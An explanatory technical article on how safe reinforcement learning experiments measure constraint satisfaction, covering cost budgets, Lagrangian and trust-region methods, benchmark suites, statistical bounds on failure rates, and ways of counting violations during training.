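# Measuring constraint satisfaction and safety–performance tradeoffs in safe reinforcement learning

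## What does a safe reinforcement learning experiment measure?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it learns to favour actions that bring more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, for behaviour that the designers want to limit, such as collisions. The agent must earn as much reward as it can while keeping its cost within a set limit. An experiment in this field trains agents with one or more methods and reports how much reward and cost they accumulated.

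In one task from Safety Gym, a collection of simulated test environments that OpenAI released in 2019, a small robot can turn and drive forwards or backwards across a flat floor. It earns reward for moving towards a goal and a bonus for reaching it, after which a new goal appears elsewhere. The robot can drive across circular patches on the floor called hazards, but each time step it spends inside one adds a cost of 1. Each attempt, called an episode, lasts 1,000 time steps, and the simulator shuffles the layout before the next one. The policy is the rule, here a neural network, that turns the robot's sensor readings into actions, and training adjusts it. The episodic return is the sum of the rewards in one episode, and the episodic cost is the sum of the costs, so a robot that spends 40 time steps in hazards has an episodic cost of 40.

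The cost counts only what the designers chose to penalize. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), which introduced the suite, describes an easier constrained version of this task in which the floor also holds a vase, but the robot incurs no cost for hitting it.

### The constrained problem

Subtracting a fixed penalty for unsafe behavior from the reward can leave that behavior worthwhile. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* launch post (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fixed fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. The designer can instead set a separate limit by choosing an acceptable collision rate at the start and letting the training procedure raise the fine until the car meets that rate.

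The usual mathematical form of that alternative is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which researchers generally credit to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Write π for a policy, r_t and c_t for the reward and cost at step t, and E for the average over episodes that the policy produces. Then

J_r(π) = E[sum of r_t over an episode]

J_c(π) = E[sum of c_t over an episode]

and the problem is to

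maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

Researchers choose the cost budget, d, and a policy is feasible if J_c(π) ≤ d. In their Safety Gym experiments, Ray and colleagues set d = 25, which lets the robot spend up to 2.5% of its steps in hazards on average, though individual episodes may exceed the budget. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own budget, but Ray and colleagues combined all kinds of unsafe contact into one cost.

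Theoretical work often discounts both sums, multiplying a reward or cost t steps ahead by γ^t, with γ a little below 1. The test suites mostly report plain sums, because these are the totals of the rewards and costs that actually occurred.

The budget also marks the cost at which the system is safe enough. Ray and colleagues argue that most safety requirements have such a point, and that reducing cost below it does not make the system meaningfully safer. They therefore prefer a constraint to treating reward and cost as two goals to optimize indefinitely.

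### The methods under test

Three families of methods recur in the experiments. The simplest is a fixed penalty: the agent maximises reward minus w times cost, for a weight w that the designer picks before training. The designer cannot work out beforehand what cost a given weight will lead to. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) used a weight of 1 on every task, with a cost budget of 25. The fixed-penalty agent's final cost was 10.2 on a goal-reaching task, where it gave up reward it could have earned within the budget, and 150.8 on a box-pushing task, six times the budget.

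Lagrangian methods adjust the weight during training. The weight, now the Lagrange multiplier λ, starts at some value and changes after each round of experience:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)),

where η sets the speed. With η = 0.01 and d = 25, a measured cost of 65 raises λ by 0.40, and a cost of 20 lowers it by 0.05. PPO-Lagrangian, the most common baseline, joins this rule to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard training algorithm that on its own takes no account of cost.

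The rule responds late because λ accumulates past excess. λ keeps rising for as long as the cost is above the budget, even when the cost is falling fast, and peaks just as the cost comes back within the budget. The agent then avoids hazards more than it needs to, λ falls, and the cost climbs again. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as the behaviour of a badly tuned integral controller. They reduced the oscillation by adding one term that responds to the current excess and another that responds to how quickly the cost is changing. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, still report oscillation and frequent violations with both the original rule and the modified one, and cut violations by up to 74% with a different controller.

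Trust-region methods limit how far the policy may move in one update. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best known of these, CPO. Among the policies close to the current one, CPO selects the one with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost is within the budget. The paper proves a bound on how far the true cost can exceed the budget at each update, but the bound contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 at the common setting γ = 0.99. Because the bound is so loose, experiments are needed to measure how safe the agent is in practice.

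### Two numbers and a point of reference

A safe reinforcement learning experiment produces a pair of results, return and cost, with no set rate for converting one into the other. Tomilin and colleagues report such pairs for their version of the goal task. In this version, the cost of a hazard grows as the robot nears the hazard's centre, so cost is no longer a count of steps. Level 2 adds solid obstacles. FOCOPS is a later trust-region method.

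| Method | Level 1 return | Level 1 cost | Level 2 return | Level 2 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (no constraint) | 36.6 | 100.4 | 30.0 | 97.3 |
| PPO with fixed penalty | 27.1 | 10.2 | 23.5 | 50.2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 34.3 | 24.9 | 16.7 | 7.3 |
| FOCOPS | 37.2 | 25.1 | 73.3 | 24.6 |

On Level 1, PPO-Lagrangian has a higher return than the fixed-penalty method but more than twice the cost. Both meet a cost budget of 25, so PPO-Lagrangian is better under that budget. Someone who needed a cost below 15 would reject that policy, though training PPO-Lagrangian with a budget of 15 might have produced a suitable one.

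Each figure in the table is an average over ten seeds. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial state of the neural network, so ten seeds means ten separately trained policies. Using more seeds shows how much the outcome depends on those random choices. The team then ran 128 evaluation episodes, since a policy's behavior can be estimated better from more episodes.

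The table includes PPO, which is trained only for reward, because the other rows are hard to interpret without it. Its Level 1 cost of 100.4 is about four times the budget, so the constraint is binding, meaning that an agent must give up some of its reward-seeking behaviour to satisfy it. Ray and colleagues included unconstrained agents for the same reason, to show that their environments were not trivially safe. However, PPO finished within the budget on two of the eight Level 1 tasks in CRAX, one with a two-legged walker stepping past hazards and one with a humanoid moving under a low ceiling. A low cost on those tasks is therefore no evidence that a safety method works.

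The unconstrained agent's reward also serves as a baseline for measuring how much reward a safe agent gives up. Tomilin and colleagues traced single episodes of the goal task in which PPO went straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals, while CRPO, which alternates between improving reward and reducing cost, avoided most of the hazards and still reached 31 goals. The loss was larger on tasks that penalise moving too fast, where Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, found that PPO-Lagrangian incurred 98% less cost than PPO and earned 45% less reward.

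The unconstrained return in the reference row is the result of one algorithm with one set of settings, and a constrained method can exceed it. Gronauer (2022), in *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, used an agent trained with Trust Region Policy Optimization, another algorithm that ignores cost, to estimate an upper bound on achievable return. In principle, the best unconstrained policy must do at least as well as the best constrained one, because a constraint can only remove options, but training does not reliably find the best policy. On Level 2 in the table, FOCOPS earned more than twice PPO's return at a quarter of its cost. In a box-pushing task that Ji and colleagues tested, a constrained method called RCPO earned 5.3 times PPO's return within the budget.

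### Cost while learning

Return and cost measured after training describe the finished policy but not what the agent did while learning it. In the Safety Gym experiments, the simple robot trained for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes. A run that averaged a cost of 25 per episode throughout would spend 250,000 steps in hazards. A run that averaged 60 for the first half of training and 25 for the second would spend 425,000. If both runs ended with the same return, testing only their final policies would not reveal this difference.

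Tomilin and colleagues tracked four constrained methods through training on a CRAX task in which a humanoid must stay below a speed limit. All four satisfied the budget at the end, but three had exceeded it earlier in training. One had an average overshoot larger than the budget itself.

Whether cost during training matters depends on where the learning takes place. Achiam and colleagues give the example of an industrial robot arm learning to assemble a new product in a factory, where a bad action can damage the arm or injure someone nearby. Stooke and colleagues mention wear and tear on the robot's components. In such cases, the cost recorded during training represents real events that a safe final policy does not undo.

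When an agent learns entirely in simulation, a collision harms nobody and may help the agent learn. Gronauer therefore judged only the final policy and disregarded violations during training, reasoning that an engineer who trains in a simulator needs the policy to be safe when it moves to a real machine. That reasoning is sound for that use, and most of the field works this way. Training these algorithms on real robots is hard to imagine at the scale of recent experiments. At the control rate of the simple CRAX robot, the 500 million steps of a single training run would take about 46 days of uninterrupted driving.

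Cost during learning is still worth measuring because some agents may have to train in the real world. Ray and colleagues expected this for problems that are too hard to simulate well, especially those involving people. The algorithms they tested learn only from fresh experience, without storing old experience or building a model of their surroundings, so the agent must keep running into unsafe events to learn about them. Consistent with this, every method in Gronauer's experiments committed violations during training, and Gronauer concludes that algorithms of this type may be unsuitable for real robots that must be safe at all times.

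### The test suites and the 2019 protocol

Most of the results come from a handful of simulated suites:

- Safety Gym (2019) has three robots, three tasks and 18 environments with constraints.
- Safety-Gymnasium (2023) is its successor, with more robots, speed limits, camera input, tasks for several agents at once, and a companion library of 16 algorithms.
- Bullet-Safety-Gym (2022) offers 16 environments on PyBullet, a free physics engine, with a ball, a car, a drone and a four-legged robot.
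- *MetaDrive* (2021) is a driving simulator that generates an unlimited variety of road scenarios; in the version that *SafeDreamer* (2023) used, the cost is 1 whenever the car collides or leaves the road.
- CRAX (2026) runs both simulation and training on graphics processors, up to 200 times faster than older suites, which makes ten seeds per method affordable.

Before Safety Gym, research groups chose their own environments and evaluation methods, and Ray and colleagues found no agreed way to compare results. The 2017 CPO paper and some later work plotted cost during training and compared the curves by eye, favouring methods with fewer or smaller spikes above the limit. Other groups counted how many times the agent entered an unwanted state during training, a numerical measure that leaves out reward.

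"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposes reporting three quantities for every training run: the average episodic return, the average episodic cost, and the cost rate, which is the total cost incurred during training divided by the number of training steps. The cost rate must cover everything the agent does while learning, so it cannot be measured from separate test episodes instead. The paper acknowledges that using a rate rather than a total or a sum of violations is potentially controversial. It also proposes rules for ranking agents on the three quantities.

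Later benchmark suites followed the proposal only in part. Gronauer reports return and final cost but not the cost incurred during training. Tomilin and colleagues rank methods by final return and cost in their main results. They report violations during training in an appendix, where they measure how far cost exceeds the budget instead of the cost rate. The main tables in both papers therefore show only how safe the policy is after training.

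## When does a trained policy count as satisfying its constraint?

A trained policy usually counts as satisfying its constraint if its average cost over a number of evaluation episodes is at most the budget d. This test follows directly from the CMDP, whose constraint J_c(π) ≤ d limits only the expected cost. But very different policies can have the same expected cost, and an average over a few episodes only estimates it.

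### Policies with the same mean cost

If a constraint limits average cost to 25 per episode, three policies that each average 24 all satisfy it, even if their costs are distributed very differently. Policy A has a cost of 24 in every episode. Policy B has a cost of 0 in 90 of 100 episodes and 240 in the other 10, so it exceeds the budget almost tenfold in one episode out of ten. Policy C has a cost of 22 in half its episodes and 26 in the other half, so it exceeds the budget half the time, but only by 1.

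| Measure (d = 25) | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Violation rate: share of episodes costing more than d | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Share of episodes costing more than 4d | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Mean excess over d | 0 | 21.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of episodes with no cost at all | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Largest episodic cost | 24 | 240 | 26 |
| Mean cost of the worst 10% of episodes | 24 | 240 | 26 |

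The safety claim determines which row matters. The mean suits harms that add up, where a low-cost episode can offset a high-cost one. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) gives fuel and total exposure as examples. A, B and C would wear out a fleet of robots equally fast if the cost measured wear.

The violation rate suits a budget that must hold in every episode separately, such as a maximum dose when each episode is a different patient. It doesn't measure the size of each violation, so policy C looks five times worse than B although it never exceeds the budget by more than 1. Counting only episodes above some multiple of the budget identifies severe violations. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, use a multiple of four and call the result the catastrophe rate. On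 the hardest of their three MetaDrive driving settings, PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the budget in 39.2% of test episodes and four times the budget in 31.6%, so about four in five violations were severe by this measure. The multiple is arbitrary unless harm in the application is known to become serious at a particular level.

The mean excess combines frequency and size:

mean of max(0, cost − d) = violation rate × average overshoot of the violating episodes.

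*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini et al., 2026) reports both how often an agent exceeds its cost budget and by how much, because a low mean cost can hide frequent or large violations. The paper compares two agents, Safe AD and A-Lag, which adapt to an unfamiliar task using their record of earlier episodes. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot called Ant had to stay under a speed limit that it could discover only by exceeding it. A-Lag went over budget in 18.4% of episodes and Safe AD in 35.6%, yet both had a mean excess of about 2.2 across all episodes, because A-Lag's violations exceeded the budget by an average of 12 and Safe AD's by 6. With another simulated runner, HalfCheetah, A-Lag had the lower mean cost but violated more often, in 15.8% of episodes against 12.3%. Earlier evaluations of such agents reported only the mean cost, which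 would have made A-Lag look safer on HalfCheetah.

Some requirements forbid even one unsafe state, such as a collision with a person. The matching measure is the share of episodes with no unsafe states. Policy B does best on this measure because 90% of its episodes incur no cost, while every episode under A and C incurs some. Such a requirement calls for a budget of zero rather than 25.

The largest violation helps an engineer decide how much clearance to leave around a hazard, particularly when it is measured in metres. It can increase but never decrease as testing continues, so comparing methods requires testing each for the same number of episodes.

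Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst episodes, for a share α that the researcher chooses. With α = 10%, policy B has a CVaR of 240. With α = 20% it has a CVaR of 120, because half of the worst 20% cost nothing. The general formula is

CVaR = minimum over z of { z + E[max(0, cost − z)] / α }.

Requiring CVaR ≤ d is stricter than requiring the mean to be within the budget, because CVaR averages only the worst episodes. It suits claims about how bad those episodes are. It also takes more data to estimate than the mean, since the worst 10% of a 50-episode test is only five episodes.

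A policy that stands still can pass all of these tests. Tetteh and Fleming added signals from an image-recognition model to PPO-Lagrangian, which reduced the catastrophe rate on the hardest driving setting from 31.6% to 19.4%. However, 28.6% of the new method's episodes had no cost and almost no return, compared with 5.2% for plain PPO-Lagrangian, so some of the reduction may come from cars that hardly drove. On a racing track, none of 1,000 test episodes completed even one of the seven stages, and cost rose almost in proportion to the distance covered.

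### A test with 10,000 episodes per method

In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) set out to show that their policies never enter an unsafe state, and they chose their measures accordingly. Their method, PS2-RL, adjusts each action before the robot carries it out, so that a backup controller could still bring the robot to safety. They tested it on two simulated tasks: a vehicle is given a winding path that leaves its lane, and a drone is given a loop whose top is above a 3-metre ceiling. Following either path exactly would break the constraint, so the constraint is binding.

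Yun and colleagues trained each method with ten seeds. They periodically tested the policy on ten episodes during training and used the results to choose one checkpoint, or saved copy of the policy, for each seed. They then ran each chosen checkpoint for 1,000 episodes. An episode counted as safe only if every state in it satisfied every constraint. For each method, the table gives the share of all 10,000 episodes that were safe, the share for the worst of the ten policies, and the largest violation in any episode. SAC is Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm that ignores constraints, so they combined it with either a Lagrange multiplier or a fixed penalty of 1,000 per unsafe step. MPS switches to a recovery controller whenever the next action looks unrecoverable.

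| Method | Lane: safe episodes | Lane: worst seed | Lane: largest violation | Drone: safe episodes | Drone: worst seed | Drone: largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 30.0% | 0% | 1.03 m | 58.6% | 0% | 1.79 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 0% | 76.94 m | 70.0% | 0% | 2.41 m |
| SAC, high penalty | 100% | 100% | 0 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.004 m |
| MPS | 97.8% | 96.8% | 0.67 m | 100% | 100% | 0 |
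| PS2-RL | 100% | 100% | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

In the lane task, CPO kept more than twice as many episodes safe as SAC-Lagrangian, but its worst departure from the lane was 77 metres, compared with 1 metre for SAC-Lagrangian. In the drone task, the high-penalty agent exceeded the ceiling by 4 millimetres. That disproves a claim of zero violations, but it would hardly matter if the ceiling had been set a few centimetres below the height that was actually unsafe.

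The worst-seed column shows that a pooled percentage can be a poor measure of an individual policy. CPO's 70.0% in the drone task includes at least one policy that exceeded the ceiling in all 1,000 of its episodes.

The result for PS2-RL applies to the network together with the layer that adjusts its actions. When Yun and colleagues switched off this layer for the drone policy that tracked its path best, the drone crossed the ceiling in all 1,000 episodes. A test therefore has to run the complete system intended for deployment.

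### Choosing a checkpoint

Cost often oscillates during Lagrangian training, so one checkpoint can meet the budget while another from the same run exceeds it. Choosing the better one is reasonable, but reporting the evaluation result used to choose it is a mistake.

Suppose a training run produces 20 checkpoints that all behave exactly like policy B, with a violation rate of 10% and a mean cost of 24. A researcher tests each on ten episodes and keeps the one with the lowest cost. Each checkpoint has a 0.9^10, or 35%, chance of showing no violations, so across 20 independent tests the chance that at least one shows none is above 99.9%. The researcher would almost certainly report a cost of 0 and a violation rate of 0%, purely through sampling luck. In new episodes, the chosen checkpoint would still have a mean cost of 24. The bias grows with the number of checkpoints and shrinks with the number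 of episodes per checkpoint.

Yun and colleagues avoided this by using ten episodes to choose a checkpoint and a separate 1,000 to report its results. Choosing from only ten episodes may well lead to a mediocre checkpoint, but the longer test then measures the checkpoint that was chosen.

In one experiment, Milosevic and colleagues trained simulated humans to walk. Every 200,000 steps they ran ten episodes per seed and scored how closely the gait matched human recordings. After 100 million steps they had about 500 such scores for each method, and they reported the highest average over three seeds. Their method scored 75.9%, 70.1% and 62.9% on three body models, against 75.8%, 69.3% and 64.6% for an existing method. They accurately describe these as the best observed values, but choosing the highest average inflates both methods' scores by an unknown amount, and the methods differ by less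 than two percentage points on each body model.

Reporting the final checkpoint, as Tetteh and Fleming did, removes the need to choose one. But when a run oscillates, its end point is arbitrary, and stopping a little earlier could change whether the policy counts as satisfying the constraint.

### What a clean record shows

PS2-RL had no failures in 1,000 episodes of each policy. How high could a policy's failure rate be, given such a record? Let p be the probability that one episode fails, and suppose that the n test episodes are independent. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

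(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

p ≈ 3/n,

because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

| Test episodes, none failed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

(For 20 episodes the exact formula gives 14%, slightly below the 15% from 3/n.)

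The same calculation works for any event that either happens in an episode or doesn't, such as a cost above d or above 4d. It assumes one fixed policy, and it is invalid if the researcher chose that policy because it had no failures in those same episodes. Pooling the ten PS2-RL policies gives 10,000 episodes without a failure and a bound of 0.03%, but that bound applies to the average failure rate of the ten. The bound for each policy separately is 0.3%, and neither bound covers a policy from an eleventh training run.

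The test episodes must also come from the conditions in which the policy will operate. Tetteh and Fleming found that the version of MetaDrive they used drew every test scenario from the training pool, so their failure rates don't measure how often policies fail on unfamiliar roads.

Besides reporting the count, Yun and colleagues prove that their policies stay safe from every starting state their backup controller can handle. The proof requires an exact model of how the robot moves. For methods without a proof, the test is the only evidence of safety.

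### Searching for rare failures

Random testing becomes impractical when failures are rare but serious. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a car company that decides the harm of one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. To justify putting the car on the road, the company must show that the car causes fewer than one such accident per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, that takes 300 million miles without an accident.

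In their simulations, a humanoid trained for 300,000 episodes to stand without falling still fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A test of 1,000 episodes would miss such a failure 99 times out of 100. A 95% chance of seeing at least one fall would require about 330,000 test episodes, more than the number used for training.

Uesato and colleagues instead tested the agent from starting positions where it seemed likely to fail. Agents fail much more often early in training, and the researchers assumed that later failures come from similar starting positions. They trained a network on the records from training to predict the probability of failure from each starting position. To find a failure, they drew many starting positions, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

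| Median episodes needed to find one failure | Random testing | Guided search | Typical saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Simulated humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

Finding a failure shows that the failure rate is above zero but not how high it is, because the search deliberately seeks out difficult starts. Importance sampling corrects for this. The tester draws starting positions x from a distribution q that favours risky ones, and weights each failure by how likely x is in normal operation divided by how likely it is in the test:

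estimated failure rate = (1/n) × sum over failures of p(x)/q(x),

where p is the normal distribution of starting positions. Suppose that 1% of starts are difficult, and that the policy fails from a tenth of those and never from the rest, so its true failure rate is 0.1%. A tester who draws difficult starts half the time will see about five failures in 100 episodes. Difficult starts are 50 times as common in this test as in normal operation, so each failure counts as 0.02. The estimate is 5 × 0.02 / 100, or 0.1%, which is correct. Random testing would need 5,000 episodes to see five failures.

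The estimate is right on average for any q that gives every possible failure some chance of being sampled, but with a poor q it varies widely from one test to the next. If the policy in the example also failed occasionally from ordinary starts, each of those failures would have a weight of 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. One of them would add about two percentage points to the estimate, and a test with none would make the estimate far too low. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their search does not work if the finished agent fails in ways unlike those of its earlier versions.

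Recent work keeps importance sampling but guards against extreme weights. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) evaluates a policy for the four-legged Go2 robot. The policy fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 episodes, so random testing would need about 2,800 episodes for one expected failure and 280,000 for a hundred. The paper's method samples mostly risky situations but includes some ordinary ones so that every failure can still be sampled. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses a similar mixture to keep every weight below a known limit, which lets it give an upper bound on the failure probability at a stated level of confidence, as the 3/n rule does for random testing.

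Researchers who test language models have the same difficulty. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) shifts its sampling step by step towards the inputs on which a model fails, then reweights the failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) deliberately makes a model fail more often, then infers the original failure rate. Its main estimate extrapolates from the altered model and assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate changes linearly. The paper uses importance sampling only as a cross-check, because a batch of practical size can miss failures that the altered model rarely produces.

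None of the 2026 comparisons of safe reinforcement learning methods described here used such a search.

### Which policy, and which cost?

Several choices in the test can move a policy across the budget without any change in its training.

Most policy networks output a probability distribution over actions. During training, the agent samples from this distribution because randomness helps it explore. At test time, many researchers use the mean action instead, as Yun and colleagues and Tetteh and Fleming did, though Kwon and colleagues continued to sample. Taking the mean action gives a different, deterministic policy, whose cost may be higher or lower than that of the sampled one. Randomness can push a robot into a nearby hazard, but it can also free a robot stuck in one.

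Tetteh and Fleming report both training and test costs for two variants of their method on the racing track, where the budget was 25. The final training costs, with sampled actions, were 30.5 and 40.2. In a separate test of the same checkpoints with deterministic actions, the costs were 36.8 and 39.6. Both variants exceeded the budget in training and in the test, but the gap between their costs was smaller in the test, at 2.8 rather than 9.7.

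The random actions may not explain all of that change, because the training log also averages over several policies. The software reports the mean cost of the last 100 completed episodes. Each round of training on this task contained about 20 episodes, so the logged cost covers roughly five successive policies, and the researcher saves only the last one.

The theory has a similar gap, because convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods often cover the average of all the policies produced during training but not the last one. If training alternates between policies with costs of 10 and 40, the average cost is 25, which satisfies a budget of 25. Deploying that average would require keeping all the policies and picking one at random before each episode. Deploying only the last policy gives a cost of either 10 or 40.

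Discounting can affect whether a policy counts as satisfying its constraint more than any of these. Many algorithms are trained on a discounted cost but evaluated on the undiscounted sum. With γ = 0.99 and an even cost of 0.025 per step, the undiscounted sum over 1,000 steps is 25, but the discounted sum is only 2.5. An algorithm that applied the budget of 25 to the discounted sum could therefore allow an undiscounted cost of 250. Discounting also gives later costs less weight. A cost at step 500 has a weight of 0.0066, so 40 collisions in the second half of an episode would add less than 0.3 to the discounted sum.

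Milosevic and colleagues trained policies with a per-step threshold of d(1 − γ), where d is the budget, but judged the trained policies against d itself. At γ = 0.99 and d = 25, the threshold is 0.25 per step, which would total 250 over 1,000 steps, ten times the budget. PPO-Lagrangian reduces this mismatch by adjusting its multiplier based on the undiscounted episodic cost, although the networks that estimate future cost still discount it.

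### The normalised-cost convention

Offline safe reinforcement learning trains a policy entirely from recorded data, without letting it act in the environment. The field has a standard set of recordings, DSRL, and a standard pass mark. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collected data for 38 tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive, and defined

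normalised cost = (mean episodic cost + ε) / (d + ε),

where ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero when the budget is zero. A normalised cost of 1 means that the policy has used exactly its budget. Later papers treat 1 as the limit for safety. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) prints results below 1 in bold as safe, and Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, do the same for results of at most 1.

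The ratio makes tasks with different budgets easier to compare, but it is still the mean-cost test, and policy B passes with a ratio of 0.96. Liu and colleagues list compliance with safety rules as their first criterion and write that the agent must not violate any constraint. Their ratio does not check this, since an agent can exceed the budget in many episodes and still score below 1.

Averaging normalised costs over budgets or tasks can also hide violations. Liu and colleagues train agents under several budgets to see how well each method adapts. Suppose a method ignores the budget and always incurs a cost of 15. Under budgets of 10, 20 and 40, its normalised costs are 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. Their average is 0.875, which is below the limit of 1, although the method exceeds the strictest budget. In the results of Keswani and colleagues, an existing method, LSPC, has an average normalised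 cost of 0.32 over eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, but its normalised cost on one task, CarRun, is 2.06.

A normalised cost of zero is stronger evidence, because costs cannot be negative and so cannot cancel out. FOCAL, the method Keswani and colleagues propose, has a normalised cost of 0.00 on ten of 26 tasks. They ran 20 episodes for each of three training runs, with budgets of 5 or 10. Because of rounding, 0.00 could still include one or two unsafe steps across the 60 episodes. Even if there were none, 20 episodes are only enough to put a policy's failure rate below about 14%.

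### A mean close to the limit

Comparing the measured mean with d gives a definite answer however few episodes there were. How far to trust that answer can be judged from the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the episodic costs divided by the square root of the number of episodes. Policy B has a standard deviation of 72, so after 100 episodes its standard error is 7.2, and a 95% confidence interval around a measured mean of 24 runs from about 10 to 38. Reducing the margin of error to 1, enough to separate 24 from 25, would take about 20,000 episodes. Policy A's cost does not vary, so a single episode gives its mean exactly.

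A policy is judged to satisfy the constraint if the whole interval is within the budget, and to violate it if the whole interval is above the budget. If the interval contains the budget, the result is inconclusive.

Papers rarely call a result inconclusive. Milosevic and colleagues describe one of their agents as feasible on a navigation task where its cost was 23.3 ± 11.4 and the limit was 25. Keswani and colleagues report that FOCAL satisfies the constraints on all 26 tasks, but on eight of them the limit is within one standard deviation of the mean cost. On a button-pressing task, the cost, normalised so that the limit is 1, was 0.91 ± 0.41 over three training runs. With so few runs, a 95% interval for the mean reaches about 1.9, so the data are compatible with an average cost of nearly twice the limit.

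On another task, CarGoal2, FOCAL passes with a mean cost of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 1.10 across three trained policies. Because costs cannot be negative, two of the policies must have had costs close to zero, well within the budget, and the third a cost of about 1.9, roughly 90% over it.

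## How should violations during training be counted?

The simplest measure is the cost rate that Ray and colleagues proposed:

ρ_c = total cost during training / number of training steps.

A Safety Gym robot that spends 25 of the 1,000 steps in every training episode inside hazards has a cost rate of 0.025.

### What the cost rate counts

Ray and colleagues prefer the cost rate mainly because it tracks safety outcomes directly. A lower rate means fewer unsafe events per step. The rate also counts cost within the budget, which they argue a measure should not ignore because equal amounts of cost usually carry equal risk. If each unit of cost is a broken vase, an agent that breaks 20 vases per episode does the same damage whether its budget is 10 or 30.

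Dividing by the number of steps allows comparisons between training runs of different lengths, and it gives a simple link to the budget. If training episodes last T steps on average, the average episode stayed within the budget when

ρ_c × T ≤ d.

With d = 25 and T = 1,000, the cost rate must be at most 0.025.

T has to be the actual average episode length, because in some tasks an episode ends when the robot falls. If each unsafe step costs 1, a robot that breaks a speed limit on every step and falls after 20 steps has an episodic cost of 20. This is within a budget of 25, so the robot passes the test above, even though its cost rate is 1, the highest possible.

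In their experiments, Ray and colleagues divided each method's cost rate by that of unconstrained PPO and averaged the results over 18 environments. PPO-Lagrangian scored 0.245 and CPO 0.646. The budget permits some cost, so PPO-Lagrangian could score 0.245 even though its final policies were, on average, close to satisfying the constraint. For example, if PPO had a cost of 100 per episode throughout training, an agent with a cost of exactly 25 per episode would score 0.25.

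Averaging over a long run can also hide high costs early in training, as Ray and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose an agent incurs a cost of 100 per episode for its first million steps and 10 per episode after that. After two million steps, its cost rate is 0.055, more than twice the 0.025 allowed. After ten million steps, the rate has fallen to 0.019, although the total cost has risen from 110,000 to 190,000. Studies of robots that learn in the real world should therefore report the total cost alongside the rate.

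Ray and colleagues themselves also object that a run whose cost swings widely can have the same cost rate as one whose cost is constant, even though they consider the unstable run clearly worse.

### Counting only the excess

An alternative is to count only cost above the budget. Stooke and colleagues did this in 2020 by adding up max(0, J_c − d) over all the policies that a training run produced. Tomilin and colleagues use a time average instead, and express it as a fraction of the budget:

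cumulative violation = average over training of max(0, C(t) − d) / d,

where C(t) is the episodic cost of the policy after t training steps. A value of 0 means that the policy's cost never exceeded the budget during training, and 0.5 means that the excess, averaged over the whole of training, was half the budget. Dividing by d puts tasks with different budgets on one scale, but it rules out a budget of zero.

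The table compares the two measures for four imaginary training runs with 1,000-step episodes and a budget of 25.

| Cost per episode during training | Cost rate | Cumulative violation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady at 25 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Alternating between 0 and 50 | 0.025 | 0.5 |
| Steady at 5 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Steady at 37.5 | 0.0375 | 0.5 |

The alternating run exceeds the budget by 25 half the time, so its average excess is 12.5, or half the budget. Its cost rate is the same as that of the run that is steady at 25. Cumulative violation distinguishes these two runs, but it is the same for steady costs of 25 and 5, although the agent with a cost of 25 spends five times as long in hazards. It is also the same for the alternating run and the run that is steady at 37.5, so it does not measure oscillation itself.

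The cost rate measures how much unsafe behaviour took place per step of training, while cumulative violation measures how far the agent exceeded the designer's budget. Which to use depends on what the budget means. If every collision does similar damage, the cost rate is the better guide. If the budget marks a real threshold, such as the amount of wear that routine maintenance can repair, cumulative violation is better because only the excess matters.

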